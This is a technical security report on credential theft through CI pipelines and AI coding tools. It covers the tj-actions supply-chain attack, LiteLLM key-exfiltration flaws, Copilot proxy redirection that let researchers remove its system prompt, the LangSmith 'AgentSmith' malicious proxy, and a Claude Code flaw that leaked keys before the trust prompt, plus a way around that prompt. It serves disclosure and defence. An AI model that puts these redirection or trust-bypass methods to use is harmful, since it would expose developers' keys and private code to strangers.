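GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, lets users assemble jobs from ready-made components called actions, many of them written by volunteers. One of these, `tj-actions/changed-files`, lists the files that a proposed change affects. An attack on it affected more than 23,000 repositories, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025).

Most projects choose a version of an action by its tag, a label such as `v45` that the action's owner can move to different code. On 14 March 2025 an attacker with a stolen token added malicious code to the changed-files action and moved its tags to that code. *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025) gives the time as 16:57 UTC and reports that all 361 tags were moved. After that, even a job that had used the same tag for a year ran the attacker's code.

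*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Gil, Hahami and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the malicious code in tj-actions/changed-files searched the runner's memory for credentials and printed them in the job's log. Blocking connections to unknown servers would not have stopped this leak, because the secrets were exposed in the log itself. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, adds that the secrets might be encoded twice, so a search of the logs for strings that look like keys could miss them.

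The damage was smaller than the first reports suggested. The security company Endor Labs found that only 218 repositories leaked secrets, about one in a hundred of those that used the action, according to SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed*. Most of those secrets were tokens that GitHub creates for a single run and cancels when the run ends. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, also found Docker Hub passwords, Amazon cloud keys and personal access tokens in the logs, but it could confirm only 1% of the secrets as still valid by the time it tested them.

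GitGuardian suspected that the attacker had a particular target in mind, because it is hard to collect secrets from logs quickly and automatically. Gil and colleagues found that, before the wider attack, the attacker had targeted an open-source project of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase but had not managed to use its secrets or publish anything.

The attacker reached tj-actions through a series of stolen tokens:

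- In late November 2024 a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that looks for errors in code, put a personal access token into a CI workflow, the file that defines a job. In early December an attacker stole it through a pull request, according to SC Media's *Exposed SpotBugs token caused GitHub supply chain intrusion, report finds*.
- With that token the attacker eventually gained access to reviewdog, a set of code-review tools, and altered one of its actions on 11 March 2025. CISA puts the alteration between 18:42 and 20:31 UTC, a little under two hours.
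- tj-actions used the reviewdog action in its own CI. The altered action exposed the token of a tj-actions account that could write to the project, and the attacker used that token on 14 March.

### Untrusted builds get no secrets

Travis CI's documented policy is now the usual one. GitHub Actions, for example, by default withholds stored secrets from builds of pull requests from forks and issues them a read-only token. An outsider's code can still run and waste the project's computing time, but it has no valuable credentials to steal. As a result, tests that need a real credential, such as a test against a paid service, can't run on an outsider's pull request until a maintainer takes it over.

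GitHub makes an exception for workflows that start on an event called `pull_request_target`, which can access secrets. Attackers used this exception to get into SpotBugs. GitHub provides the event for chores like labeling new pull requests, which need permission to write to the project but don't need to run the outsider's code. If the workflow also downloads and runs the proposed code, that code gets access to the secrets. A maintainer can make this mistake in a line or two, and the workflow will still appear to work correctly.

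The rule is harder to apply when an agent runs in CI, because the agent can act on text from an outsider as well as on code. It also runs in headless mode, so nobody is present to answer a trust prompt.

The rule would not have stopped the other two attacks, because Codecov's customers and the users of `changed-files` ran the altered code in their own trusted builds. For third-party tools, the useful precaution is to fix exactly which code the job runs. Codecov's checksum did this for the one customer known to have used it. In GitHub Actions, a project can name an action by its commit hash, which is computed from the code itself, instead of by a tag. The attacker could move all 361 tags but couldn't make an old hash refer to new code.

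Pinning an action's version does not pin the other actions it calls, which may be referenced by tag. A project that pins every action it lists can therefore still run altered code from an action it calls indirectly. SecurityWeek reports that more than 3,000 other actions used reviewdog's directly, and Palo Alto Networks counted nearly 160,000 dependents three levels down.

Dividing the work into several jobs also helps. Limiting a secret to one step of a job is not enough, because the code in `changed-files` read the memory of the whole runner. Publishing in a separate job on its own runner, with as few outside tools as possible, keeps the publishing credential away from the code that builds and tests.

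### Tokens issued for a single job

The attack on reviewdog came about three months after the theft of the SpotBugs token. A token that had expired at the end of its job would have been useless by then. In the case of `changed-files`, a thief would have had to use one of GitHub's temporary tokens before the run ended, as Henrik Plate of Endor Labs explains in Raywood's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens*. Plate noted that an attacker can pause the run on purpose to make time for this, but that this one hadn't. SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought* notes that the Docker, npm and Amazon credentials in the same logs had no such limit.

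GitHub can issue a temporary token for its own site because it runs both the job and the site. For other services, CI systems use OpenID Connect, a standard by which one service vouches for an identity to another with a signed statement. PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and npm both use it for a feature called trusted publishing. It works as follows:

1. The package's owner tells the registry, once, which repository and which workflow may publish the package.
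2. When the publishing job runs, it requests an identity token from the CI service. The token is a signed statement of which repository and workflow the job belongs to, which service the token is meant for and when it expires.
3. The job sends the identity token to the registry.
4. The registry checks the signature with the CI service's public key, checks that the token is addressed to it and compares the repository and workflow with the owner's entry.
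5. If everything matches, the registry accepts the job as the publisher and gives it a credential that works for a short time and only for that package. On PyPI it lasts 15 minutes.

The project stores no publishing token, so untrusted code in another job can't find one in its environment. The identity token also specifies its audience, the server meant to accept it, as Jones and Hardt advised for bearer tokens in 2012. If the token reaches the wrong server, it can be misused at the registry only if the registry is its audience. The large cloud providers accept identity tokens in the same way, so a job can install software on a company's servers without a permanent cloud key.

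Trusted publishing doesn't protect a job that runs malicious code while it has permission to publish. That code can request its own identity token and upload a package before the job ends. The token identifies the right repository and workflow, so the registry accepts the upload. Short-lived tokens reduce what a thief can do later, but a project still has to keep untrusted code out of the publishing job.

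### How far the change has come

GitHub Actions has supported OpenID Connect since 2021, PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. In December 2025 npm also revoked its oldest kind of token, which never expired, and it now limits new publishing tokens to 90 days. But at the end of 2025 both registries still accepted stored tokens for publishing, so projects did not have to switch to trusted publishing.

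Many projects were slow to replace stored keys with identity tokens. CI logs from March 2025 contained cloud keys and npm tokens, more than three years after GitHub had offered identity tokens as an alternative to the cloud keys. Some of the delay is beyond a project's control, since a job can use an identity token only where the receiving service accepts one.

A larger attack followed in 2026 on Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. According to Endor Labs, the malicious code ran in more than 10,000 CI workflows. Stolen credentials helped the attackers compromise LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models. As a fallback for getting data out, the malware could use a stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and upload the encrypted secrets there. A list of approved hosts would probably not have stopped this, because GitHub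 Actions jobs must be able to reach GitHub.

Coding agents can add to the long-lived secrets stored in CI, because they can authenticate to a model provider with an ordinary API key instead of a short-lived token.

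## 2024 to mid-2025: How AI tools attach provider keys, and the first redirected requests

To call a model, an AI tool has to choose which credential to attach and which server to send the request to. npm leaked tokens because its choice of token didn't depend on the server. The same problem recurred in AI tools with provider credentials, the API keys or sign-in tokens that tools use with their model providers. Between September 2024 and June 2025, researchers described three AI tools that could be made to send a provider credential to a server the provider didn't run. In all three cases, the server's address came from somewhere other than a file in a cloned project.

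### Which key belongs with a new address

The usual reasons for changing the base URL also call for a different credential. With a company gateway, according to Anthropic, Claude Code authenticates with a credential that the organization issues instead of the developer's own sign-in. The gateway can hold the credential for the real provider, so staff never handle it.

A regional address needs the credential the developer already has. OpenAI's example, `https://us.api.openai.com/v1`, belongs to the same company as the default server. A local model usually needs no credential. OpenAI's example settings for Ollama, a program that runs models on the developer's own machine, contain a `localhost` address and no key.

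A client given only a new address can't distinguish between these cases. Attaching its existing credential is right for the regional address and harmless for the local model, but it sends the developer's personal key to the operator of a gateway, and the key is compromised if that operator is a stranger.

### How Claude Code makes a model call

When a machine has several credentials, Claude Code uses the first one it finds in the following order, which Anthropic documented in late 2026.

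| Order | Credential | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credentials for Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | Companies that buy access to Claude from a cloud provider |
| 2 | `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN` | Gateways that expect a bearer token |
| 3 | `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` | Direct use of Anthropic's API |
| 4 | Output of the `apiKeyHelper` command | Keys that change, such as short-lived tokens from a vault |
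| 5 | `CLAUDE_CODE_OAUTH_TOKEN` | CI jobs and scripts |
| 6 | An Anthropic profile or federation credential | Sign-ins without an API key, and jobs that exchange an identity token |
| 7 | Stored sign-in from the `/login` command | Subscribers (the default) |

Some profiles rank below the stored sign-in. The order does not apply to a person who has signed in through Anthropic's own gateway software, because Claude Code then uses only the token that the gateway issued. This is safer than the other arrangements because the server that receives the token also issued it.

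An environment variable takes precedence over a stored sign-in, so if a subscriber sets `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` for another program, Claude Code may use it too. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks once whether to use the key and remembers the answer, but in headless mode (`-p`) it uses the key without asking.

Claude Code normally keeps the sign-in token in the macOS Keychain or, on Linux, in a file that only the user's account can read. This protects the token from other users of the machine but doesn't stop Claude Code from sending it to the wrong server if the base URL is wrong.

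Apart from the choice of cloud provider, this order doesn't depend on the address. Claude Code reads the address separately, from `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, and contacts `api.anthropic.com` if that variable is unset. A developer can check for a custom address with the `/status` command, which shows a base URL only if one is set.

Unlike a developer working alone, a company has administrators who can restrict the address on the machines they manage. An administrator lists the permitted services in a setting called `allowedProviders`, and Claude Code won't start a session with any other. To permit a gateway, the administrator adds custom endpoints to the list and sets the gateway's URL in the same managed settings.

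Claude Code sends `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN` in the `Authorization` header and `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` in `x-api-key`. It puts the output of `apiKeyHelper` in both, so the helper works with gateways that read either header. If the HTTP client removes only the `Authorization` header on a redirect, the redirected request still carries the copy in `x-api-key`.

Suppose that a developer has signed in with a subscription and set none of the credential variables, and that the base URL is `https://gateway.example`. The next model call goes like this:

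1. Claude Code works down the list of credentials and finds only the stored sign-in.
2. It reads the base URL and gets `gateway.example`.
3. It puts the sign-in token in an `Authorization: Bearer` header.
4. It sends the request, with the token, to `gateway.example`.

Anthropic's gateway instructions have the developer set both an address and a credential, but Claude Code also runs with only the address. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don't Expect* (2026) reports tests of this case. The researchers planted a recognizable fake token, ran an ordinary command and found the token in the header that reached their own server. When they removed the file containing the stored sign-in, no token arrived. All six builds they sampled, from 2.1.152 to 2.1.220, forwarded the token.

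The researchers also found that setting `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` stopped Claude Code from sending the sign-in token in headless mode, but in two interactive sessions it sent the token anyway. They couldn't explain the difference. The reason may be that, according to Anthropic's documentation, an interactive session doesn't use the key until the user has approved it. Setting the variable is no protection in either case, because if Claude Code uses the key instead of the token, it presumably sends the key to the same wrong server.

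A thief's access depends on which credential Claude Code sent. Backslash Security found that a `/login` token has five permissions, covering model requests, the user's profile, file uploads, Claude Code sessions and tool servers. Anthropic doesn't document the tool server permission. The token can't create API keys. The token in `CLAUDE_CODE_OAUTH_TOKEN` lasts a year but can only make model requests. An API key has no built-in renewal. Anthropic now labels creating one during sign-in "legacy" and recommends a sign-in that Claude Code renews automatically.

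### How Codex pairs an address with a key

Codex groups these choices by provider. The `model_provider` setting selects an entry, which contains the address and specifies where the credential comes from. A schematic entry for a company gateway looks like this:

```toml
model_provider = "gateway"

[model_providers.gateway]
name = "Company gateway"
base_url = "https://gateway.example/v1"
env_key = "GATEWAY_KEY"
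http_headers = { "X-Team" = "payments" }
```

Codex reads the value of `GATEWAY_KEY` from the environment and sends it to `gateway.example`. The `http_headers` line adds a fixed header to each request, which a gateway might use here to charge the right team. Secrets are better placed in `env_http_headers`, which fills headers from environment variables, because the file stores `http_headers` values as plain text.

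This is closer to host binding than setting the address and key separately. A developer who uses both OpenAI and Mistral has a key for each, and switching providers also switches the key. The exception is `openai_base_url`, which moves the built-in OpenAI provider to another address without a new entry, so the developer's OpenAI credential behaves like npm's unscoped tokens.

Pairing a key with an address doesn't guarantee a safe connection. One of OpenAI's examples combines `OPENAI_API_KEY` with a proxy address that begins with `http://`. A developer who copied it would send the key unencrypted over any network between their machine and the proxy.

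An entry can also name a command that prints a token, instead of naming a variable. In OpenAI's example, Codex runs a program called `fetch-codex-token`, gives it five seconds to finish, and runs it again every five minutes. This lets a company use short-lived tokens. Claude Code does the same with `apiKeyHelper` and keeps the output for five minutes by default.

These commands resemble Git's credential helpers, but Codex sends them nothing on standard input, so they have no host name to check. Protection has to come from the entry, which attaches the command to one provider.

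### What else the request carries

A request sent to the wrong server exposes more than the credential. Nelson reports in *New Jailbreaks Allow Users to Manipulate GitHub Copilot*, on the security news site Dark Reading, that researchers at the security company Apex intercepted requests from GitHub's coding assistant. The requests contained Copilot's system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), the user's prompt, and the history of earlier prompts and answers.

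A coding agent's history also includes the results of its actions. If the agent has listed a folder, read the commit log and opened a few files, the history contains file names, commit messages and source code, and later requests can send them again. One redirected request near the end of a session can therefore expose much of what the agent has seen, including code that remains exposed after the developer revokes the key.

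Some requests also include headers that a company adds for its own gateway. Claude Code reads these from the `ANTHROPIC_CUSTOM_HEADERS` variable, and Anthropic gives a tenant identifier and a routing key as examples. These headers matter less than the API key, but an outsider who sees them can learn something about how the company's systems are organized.

Claude Code doesn't send all its traffic to the base URL. It sends version checks and telemetry to Anthropic and other services such as GitHub, and before it fetches a web page it checks the domain's safety through `api.anthropic.com`. An administrator who sees connections to Anthropic in a network log therefore can't conclude that the model requests went there too.

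Codex can also export a record of its activity to a monitoring server. The export is off by default and omits the text of prompts unless the user asks for it. The configuration entry for the server has its own address and headers. In one of OpenAI's examples, a header contains the placeholder `${OTLP_TOKEN}`, which Codex replaces with a key from the environment, so this entry also pairs an address with a secret.

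### Credentials for MCP servers

Agents also authenticate to servers unrelated to the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, such as an issue tracker or a database. Some MCP servers are programs that the agent starts on the same machine, while others run elsewhere and receive the agent's requests over HTTP.

A local server usually gets its secrets through environment variables. In Codex, the `env` setting sets specific values for the server, and `env_vars` lists other variables that Codex may pass on. The list is a useful precaution because a server that received the whole environment would also receive the provider key.

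For a remote server, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes these settings:

| Setting | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| `url` | The server's address |
| `bearer_token_env_var` | The name of the variable that contains the bearer token |
| `http_headers` | Headers with fixed values |
| `env_http_headers` | Headers whose values come from environment variables |
| `scopes` | The permissions to request when signing in with OAuth |
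| `oauth_resource` | The server for which the OAuth token is meant |

Codex keeps each server's settings in a separate entry, so it doesn't send the issue tracker's token to the database. But `bearer_token_env_var` only gives the name of a variable. If an entry names the variable that holds the provider key, Codex can't detect from the name that the key belongs elsewhere, so keeping the key safe depends on whoever writes the entry.

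With OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, the user doesn't have to put a token in a variable by hand. The agent opens a browser, the user approves access, and a login service issues a token to the agent. According to a guide by Scripps AI Enablement, Claude Code then stores the token, and some servers also accept a bearer token that the user supplies as a header.

Codex's `oauth_resource` setting identifies the server the token is for to the login service, using a parameter defined in RFC 8707. If the login service writes that server into the token and other servers check it, a malicious MCP server can't use the token elsewhere. This is the audience restriction that Jones and Hardt recommended, and it helps more here than with a provider key.

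Gateways can undo this protection if operators widen the audience of a token valid only at the gateway so that the servers behind the gateway also accept the token. LiteLLM, whose gateway also handles MCP traffic, advises operators to exchange the token for a new one instead, because a wider audience "turns one bearer into a key for several resources".

### LiteLLM: the caller's address and the operator's key

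LiteLLM, the library that attackers compromised in 2026 after the attack on Trivy, can also run as a gateway. A company stores its provider keys there, and its programs send their requests to LiteLLM instead of directly to OpenAI or another provider.

In LiteLLM 1.38.10, a caller could use a request's `api_base` parameter to set the address of the provider to use. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-6587 Detail* (2024), LiteLLM sent the request to that address with the OpenAI key from its own configuration, so a caller who gave the address of their own server could read the key.

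This kind of flaw is called server-side request forgery because an outsider causes someone else's server to send a request. The usual concern is that the server can reach internal machines that the outsider can't. In LiteLLM's case, the request also delivered a key. OSV's *GHSA-g26j-5385-hhw3* (2024) rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and lists 1.44.8 as the first fixed version.

The parameter was meant to let LiteLLM callers use their own provider account, with its own key and address. LiteLLM mistakenly sent the operator's key to the address the caller supplied.

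The fix, in version 1.44.8, rejected requests that contained `api_base`, but it checked only the top level of the request. Other parts of LiteLLM, including a feature that tests whether a model connection works, still accepted the parameter inside a nested group of settings. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports reproducing the theft through that feature on versions up to 1.82.0. A caller could steal a secret by naming an environment variable in the request, because LiteLLM would fill in its value.

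Zenity Labs also recorded attempts to exploit this. Its honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) received 2,721 requests from 21 addresses between 7 April and 1 June 2026. All but 17 targeted the connection test and appeared to come from one automated tool. The servers were decoys, so these figures measure attempts, not stolen keys. A real gateway was open to these requests if its operator had not set a master key (LiteLLM's administrator password) or had kept the example value from the documentation. LiteLLM 1.83.14, released on 27 April, rejects requests that name environment variables.

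Another advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (September 2026), reported that any user with a login could still redirect a request and receive the operator's provider credentials, because LiteLLM's checks missed some parameters and some of the places where a caller could put them. Versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 fixed this.

Three rounds of repair suggest that searching requests for forbidden fields is a weak defense. LiteLLM would be safer if it attached the operator's key only when the operator had configured the destination. If a check then missed a field, LiteLLM might still send the request to the wrong place, but without the key.

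LiteLLM now rejects API addresses supplied by callers by default, according to its *Clientside LLM Credentials* documentation. An operator can allow them for particular models and supply a pattern that the address must match. Since version 1.111.0, every configured model that might serve the request must allow the address. Earlier versions checked only one model and applied its setting to the whole group.

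Callers can still supply their own key without special permission, and it replaces the operator's key for that request. This is much less risky for the operator, because the caller's key goes to an address the operator chose and the operator's key isn't sent.

### GitHub Copilot: a user redirects their own assistant

In January 2025 Apex reported that a user could redirect Copilot's traffic by changing a debugging option in its configuration that specifies a proxy. Its researchers pointed the option at their own server and asked Copilot for a code suggestion, and the server received the token that Copilot uses to authenticate. Nelson reports that the researchers could then use OpenAI's models without Copilot's limits and without paying.

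An ordinary proxy can't read HTTPS traffic, so the option seems to have worked more like a base URL. The server could also alter what passed through it. *Why Securing Prompts Will Never Be Enough*, an article by Oren Saban of Apex in Cyber Defense Magazine, adds that the researchers could remove the entire system prompt, including the instructions that limit what Copilot will do.

In this case, the user set the address and the token came from their own copy of Copilot, so the user lost nothing. The risk was to the companies that paid for the models, because someone could use the models outside the terms of a Copilot subscription. Apex considered this a vulnerability, while GitHub classed it as an "abuse issue". GitHub told Dark Reading that it would continue to invest in preventing such abuse, but didn't announce a specific change to the setting.

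GitHub's view is reasonable if the user changes the setting, as its classification assumes. A program can't reliably hide a bearer token from the person who runs it, so a company has to limit misuse on its own servers, for example by restricting what each token can do. But if a malicious program or a stranger's settings file made the same change, the user would be the victim rather than the abuser, losing a token and a history of prompts.

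### AgentSmith: an agent that came with its own proxy

LangSmith is a platform from the company LangChain for building, testing and monitoring programs that use language models. Users share prompts and ready-made agents in its public library, Prompt Hub. Someone who shared an agent could include its connection settings, such as the address of a proxy.

On 17 June 2025 The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw that Sasi Levi and Gal Moyal of Noma Security had found in this feature and named AgentSmith. An attacker could publish a useful-looking agent already set to use the attacker's proxy. When another user adopted and ran the agent, that user's traffic went through the attacker's server. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* lists OpenAI API keys, uploaded files and voice recordings among the data the attacker could collect. The flaw had a severity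 rating of 8.8 out of 10.

Of the three cases, this one most resembles the later flaws in coding agents, because the address came with something the user had obtained from a stranger and the key belonged to the user.

LangChain deployed a fix within eight days of hearing about the problem, according to BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data*. LangSmith now warns users who try to copy an agent with a custom proxy, and the agent's description page shows a permanent banner. LangChain said the flaw affected only people who chose to use malicious public prompts, whom it called "a small subset of our user base".

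That may be true of the numbers, but those users chose an agent and probably gave little thought to its proxy. The warning shows them the proxy and lets them decide. LangChain could have gone further by removing the proxy address when a user copies an agent, or by requiring a new key for it. Either change would have inconvenienced people who share agents that depend on a legitimate proxy.

A warning on a web page also can't help a program that fetches prompts by itself. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* describes this problem in LangSmith's library, which developers use to load shared prompts into their own programs. The library could build software objects from a prompt instead of only reading it as text, so a malicious public prompt could give the program a model client already set to use the attacker's base URL or proxy. Prompts from the developer's own organization load without any additional warning,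 including any that an attacker plants there with a colleague's stolen LangSmith key.

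## October 2025 to February 2026: The Claude Code settings flaw, CVE-2026-21852

Until December 2025, a cloned project could make Claude Code send a developer's API key to a stranger's server, much as a shared agent could in LangSmith. The project's settings file could redirect Claude Code's requests, with the key attached, before the developer had answered the trust prompt. Anthropic has fixed the flaw, which is publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-21852.

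### What teams keep in the shared settings file

The file is `.claude/settings.json` in the project folder. Teams commit it so that everyone who clones the project gets the same setup. Anthropic suggests using it for permissions, plugins and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as a code formatter after every edit. A harmless file might look like this:

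```json
{
  "permissions": { "allow": ["Bash(git diff:*)"] },
  "env": { "API_TIMEOUT_MS": "1200000" }
}
```

The first setting lets Claude Code run `git diff`, which lists recent changes to the files, without asking the user. The second sets an environment variable that makes Claude Code wait up to 20 minutes for the model's server to respond.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* recommended the `env` block as a way to "roll out a set of environment variables for your whole team or organization". The block could set the base URL, so a new employee at a company with a gateway could clone the project without having to configure the gateway's address.

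A developer who had already set the correct base URL wasn't protected, because the project's value overrides the developer's own. A private `.claude/settings.local.json` would have taken precedence, but a newly cloned project doesn't normally have one. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, settings managed by an administrator override the same variable in a project's file, so a company that had set the base URL in managed settings should have been safe.

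### Requests before the trust prompt

Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu work for the security company Check Point. In 2025 they studied what a project's settings could make Claude Code do. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe the key leak along with two flaws that let a project run commands on the developer's machine. The Hacker News gives the versions that fixed those two:

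- A hook in the shared settings file could run any command once the developer had accepted the trust prompt, without the separate approval that Claude Code normally requests for commands (fixed in 1.0.87).
- A project could approve its own MCP servers in the same file, so the commands that start those servers ran before the developer had answered the trust prompt (CVE-2025-59536, fixed in 1.0.111).

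The researchers found the key leak while studying what Claude Code sends to Anthropic. They set the base URL in a project's settings to a proxy on their own machine, which let them read every request.

They then started Claude Code. Before they had touched the trust prompt, the proxy had recorded several requests. These seemed to prepare the session and included the names of files in the project and recent commit messages. Every request also carried the researchers' full API key. (They call the header that held it the authorization header, while Anthropic's documentation puts API keys in `x-api-key`.)

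Donenfeld and Vanunu conclude that the leak required no user interaction, although the developer did have to start Claude Code in the project's folder. Cloning the project or reading it on GitHub did not leak the key. But starting an agent is a natural way to find out what an unfamiliar project contains, and the trust prompt seemed to let the developer decide whether to go on. Claude Code sent the key before the developer answered, so even someone who intended to answer "no" lost it.

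An attacker could have published a useful-looking project containing the setting, or hidden the setting among other code changes in a pull request. A reviewer who started Claude Code in the proposed version would have exposed their API key before anyone merged the change. An attacker who had taken over an employee's account could also have added the setting to an internal company project, exposing the keys of everyone who used Claude Code on it.

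Donenfeld and Vanunu think reviewers were unlikely to catch the change because developers see settings files as project information and check them less carefully than code.

The file names and commit messages in these requests mattered most when they came from a company's private project, because they would have revealed to an outsider what the company was working on. The author of a public project already knows what is in it.

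### What a stolen key gave access to

Someone who stole the key could run requests at the owner's expense. A low spending limit on the account would have capped the cost, but the owner's programs could also stop working once the thief used up the credits or reached the rate limit.

A key stolen from one developer also gave access to files that colleagues in the same Workspace had uploaded to Anthropic's servers for the model to work with. Anthropic groups a company's API keys and files into Workspaces, and every key in a Workspace can reach all of its files, including those uploaded with other keys.

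Anthropic lets users download files that the model's tools have created, but not files that people have uploaded. Donenfeld and Vanunu see this restriction as a design choice and not a security measure, since anyone who can upload a file usually has the original. But a colleague in the same Workspace may not have it, and someone who stole an API key wouldn't. The researchers showed that the restriction doesn't protect a file's contents from someone with a key, because the key also lets its holder ask the model to work on the file. In their test, they recovered an identical copy of an uploaded file.

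A thief could also delete files, upload their own, or use up the Workspace's 100 GB of storage. A planted file may do more harm than a deletion, because colleagues would notice a missing file sooner than a false one.

Donenfeld and Vanunu contrast the two command flaws, which compromised a single developer's machine, with the leak, which could give an attacker access to a whole team's files through a stolen key. This understates the command flaws, because a command that runs on the developer's machine can usually read the same API key and anything else the developer can access.

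The harm a stolen key could do depended on how the team had arranged its Workspaces. If developers used Claude Code with a key from a Workspace that held no files, a thief could spend the team's money but would find no files to read.

The researchers tested with an API key. Subscribers who sign in without a key have a token instead. That token probably leaked the same way, since Backslash Security later found that Claude Code sent it to a custom address.

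### Why the severity is 5.3 in one score and 7.5 in another

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on a set of judgments about it. GitHub, which issued the CVE number, scored the key leak 5.3 ("medium"). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 ("high"). GCVE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) lists both scores and the judgments behind them.

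GitHub used version 4.0 of the system and NVD used version 3.1, which has a different formula. They also judged the flaw differently:

| Question | GitHub | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Does the victim have to do something? | Yes, but only passively | No |
| How much confidential data is exposed? | Low | High |
| Can the attacker alter data? | Low | None |
| Can the attacker disrupt service? | Low | None |
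| Does the harm spread to other systems? | No | No |
| Score | 5.3 | 7.5 |

GitHub is right that the victim has to do something, because the leak began only when a developer started Claude Code in the hostile project. If NVD had also marked user interaction as required and left everything else unchanged, its version 3.1 score would have been 6.5, which is also "medium".

NVD's confidentiality rating seems more convincing than "low," because the attacker received the entire key and could use it until the owner revoked it.

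Neither score includes harm to other systems, even though a Workspace's files are stored on Anthropic's servers, not on the machine where the leak happened. The scores understate the risk for a team that kept sensitive files in a Workspace and overstate it for a developer with a spending limit and no shared files.

A separate system, EPSS, forecasts how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its forecast for this flaw was 0.04% in early February 2026, according to CVELogic's record of the same title (2026). By 2 October it had risen to about 28%, higher than for 98% of the flaws EPSS covers. GCVE gives no reason for the rise.

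CISA recorded no known exploitation on the day the CVE was published, and Donenfeld and Vanunu don't describe any. The forecast isn't evidence that anyone has used the flaw. By October 2026, an attack could succeed only against copies of Claude Code that hadn't been updated for about ten months.

### From the report to public disclosure

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Check Point reports the leak to Anthropic |
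| 11 December 2025 | Anthropic releases version 2.0.65 |
| 28 December 2025 | Anthropic implements the fix, according to Check Point |
| 21 January 2026 | Anthropic's advisory and the CVE record appear |
| 25 February 2026 | Check Point publishes its full report |

The flaw affected every Claude Code version before 2.0.65. Sources give different dates for the fix. Check Point dates it to 28 December, and The Hacker News to January 2026, which may be the month of the advisory. The CVE record lists 2.0.65 as the patched version. Anthropic's release notes date that version to 11 December and list no release between 19 December and 7 January.

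Users therefore most likely received the fix on December 11, which would mean it took 44 days. Anthropic may have confirmed to Check Point on December 28 that the work was complete.

The release notes for 2.0.65 list a keyboard shortcut for switching models and several small repairs, but no security fix. Anthropic said nothing publicly about the flaw for another 41 days, so people who update Claude Code by hand had no particular reason to hurry. But an announcement in December would have told attackers about the flaw while many copies were still vulnerable. Waiting was probably the better choice, because Claude Code normally updates itself and most users would have had the fix before the details became public.

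The CVE record advises people who update manually to install version 2.0.65 or later. Unlike npm's advice after its 2016 leak, it doesn't tell anyone to replace their API key. A developer who had opened unfamiliar projects with an older version had good reason to revoke the key and create a new one, even without signs of misuse.

Developers who still have the projects can also check whether `.claude/settings.json` sets a base URL. If the author later removed the setting, the project's Git history may still show it, unless the author also rewrote the history.

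### What the fix changed

The fix made Claude Code wait for the developer's consent before it sends any API request. The table shows what happens when a developer starts Claude Code for the first time in a project whose settings contain a stranger's address.

| Step | Before version 2.0.65 | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Code reads the project's settings and adopts the stranger's address | Claude Code shows the trust prompt and sends no API requests |
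| 2 | Claude Code sends several requests, with the key, to that address | The developer answers |
| 3 | Claude Code shows the trust prompt | If the answer is no, the key stays on the machine |
| 4 | The developer answers, but the stranger already has the key | If the answer is yes, Claude Code adopts the address and sends the key there |

In September 2025, after Check Point's report on MCP servers, Anthropic corrected the same kind of mistake by preventing projects from starting those servers before the developer had approved them. But Claude Code still sent other requests at startup, and nobody seems to have asked whether those should also wait for approval. A review of everything Claude Code did before the trust prompt would probably have caught the key leak then.

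Each fix also made the trust prompt more important. The prompt originally read, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" According to GitLab's copy of the advisory on the hooks flaw, this didn't make clear that choosing "Yes, proceed" would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without asking again. Anthropic rewrote the prompt, and Donenfeld and Vanunu found the new version much better. They report that it included a warning about commands in the project's MCP settings. However, developers wouldn't learn from a warning about commands that their API key might go to a different company's server.

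After the fix, a project's settings file can still set the base URL, and the key still isn't tied to Anthropic's host, so the project's address takes effect once the developer accepts the prompt. Claude Code remembers the answer for each project, so the prompt mainly protects people opening a project for the first time. It does less for a team whose members accepted an internal project before an attacker changed its settings.

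The protection also depends on Claude Code knowing which folders the developer has trusted. In April 2026, OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) reported a way around the prompt, CVE-2026-40068. Claude Code decided whether a folder was trusted by using a Git file that can point to another folder, without checking the file's contents. An attacker could put a forged file in a malicious project and run commands on the developer's machine without the developer accepting the prompt.

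## April to August 2026: Trust prompts versus settings a repository may not change

The fix for CVE-2026-21852 made Claude Code wait for the developer to answer the trust prompt before it uses a base URL from a project's settings. Once the developer trusts the folder, those settings can still determine where Claude Code sends the provider credential. Codex also asks about trust, but since May 2026 it has ignored a fixed list of project settings, including the base URL, even in trusted projects.

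If the developer declines to trust a project, neither agent uses the project's address. The designs differ once a folder counts as trusted, and in headless mode, where nobody can answer the trust prompt.

### The ten settings that Codex ignores

A project can contain several `.codex/config.toml` files. Codex loads every one from the project's top folder down to the folder where the developer is working, and if two disagree, it uses the one closest to the working folder. OpenAI says that if the developer hasn't trusted the project, Codex skips all of these files, along with the project's hooks and rules, and runs with the user-level and system-wide settings.

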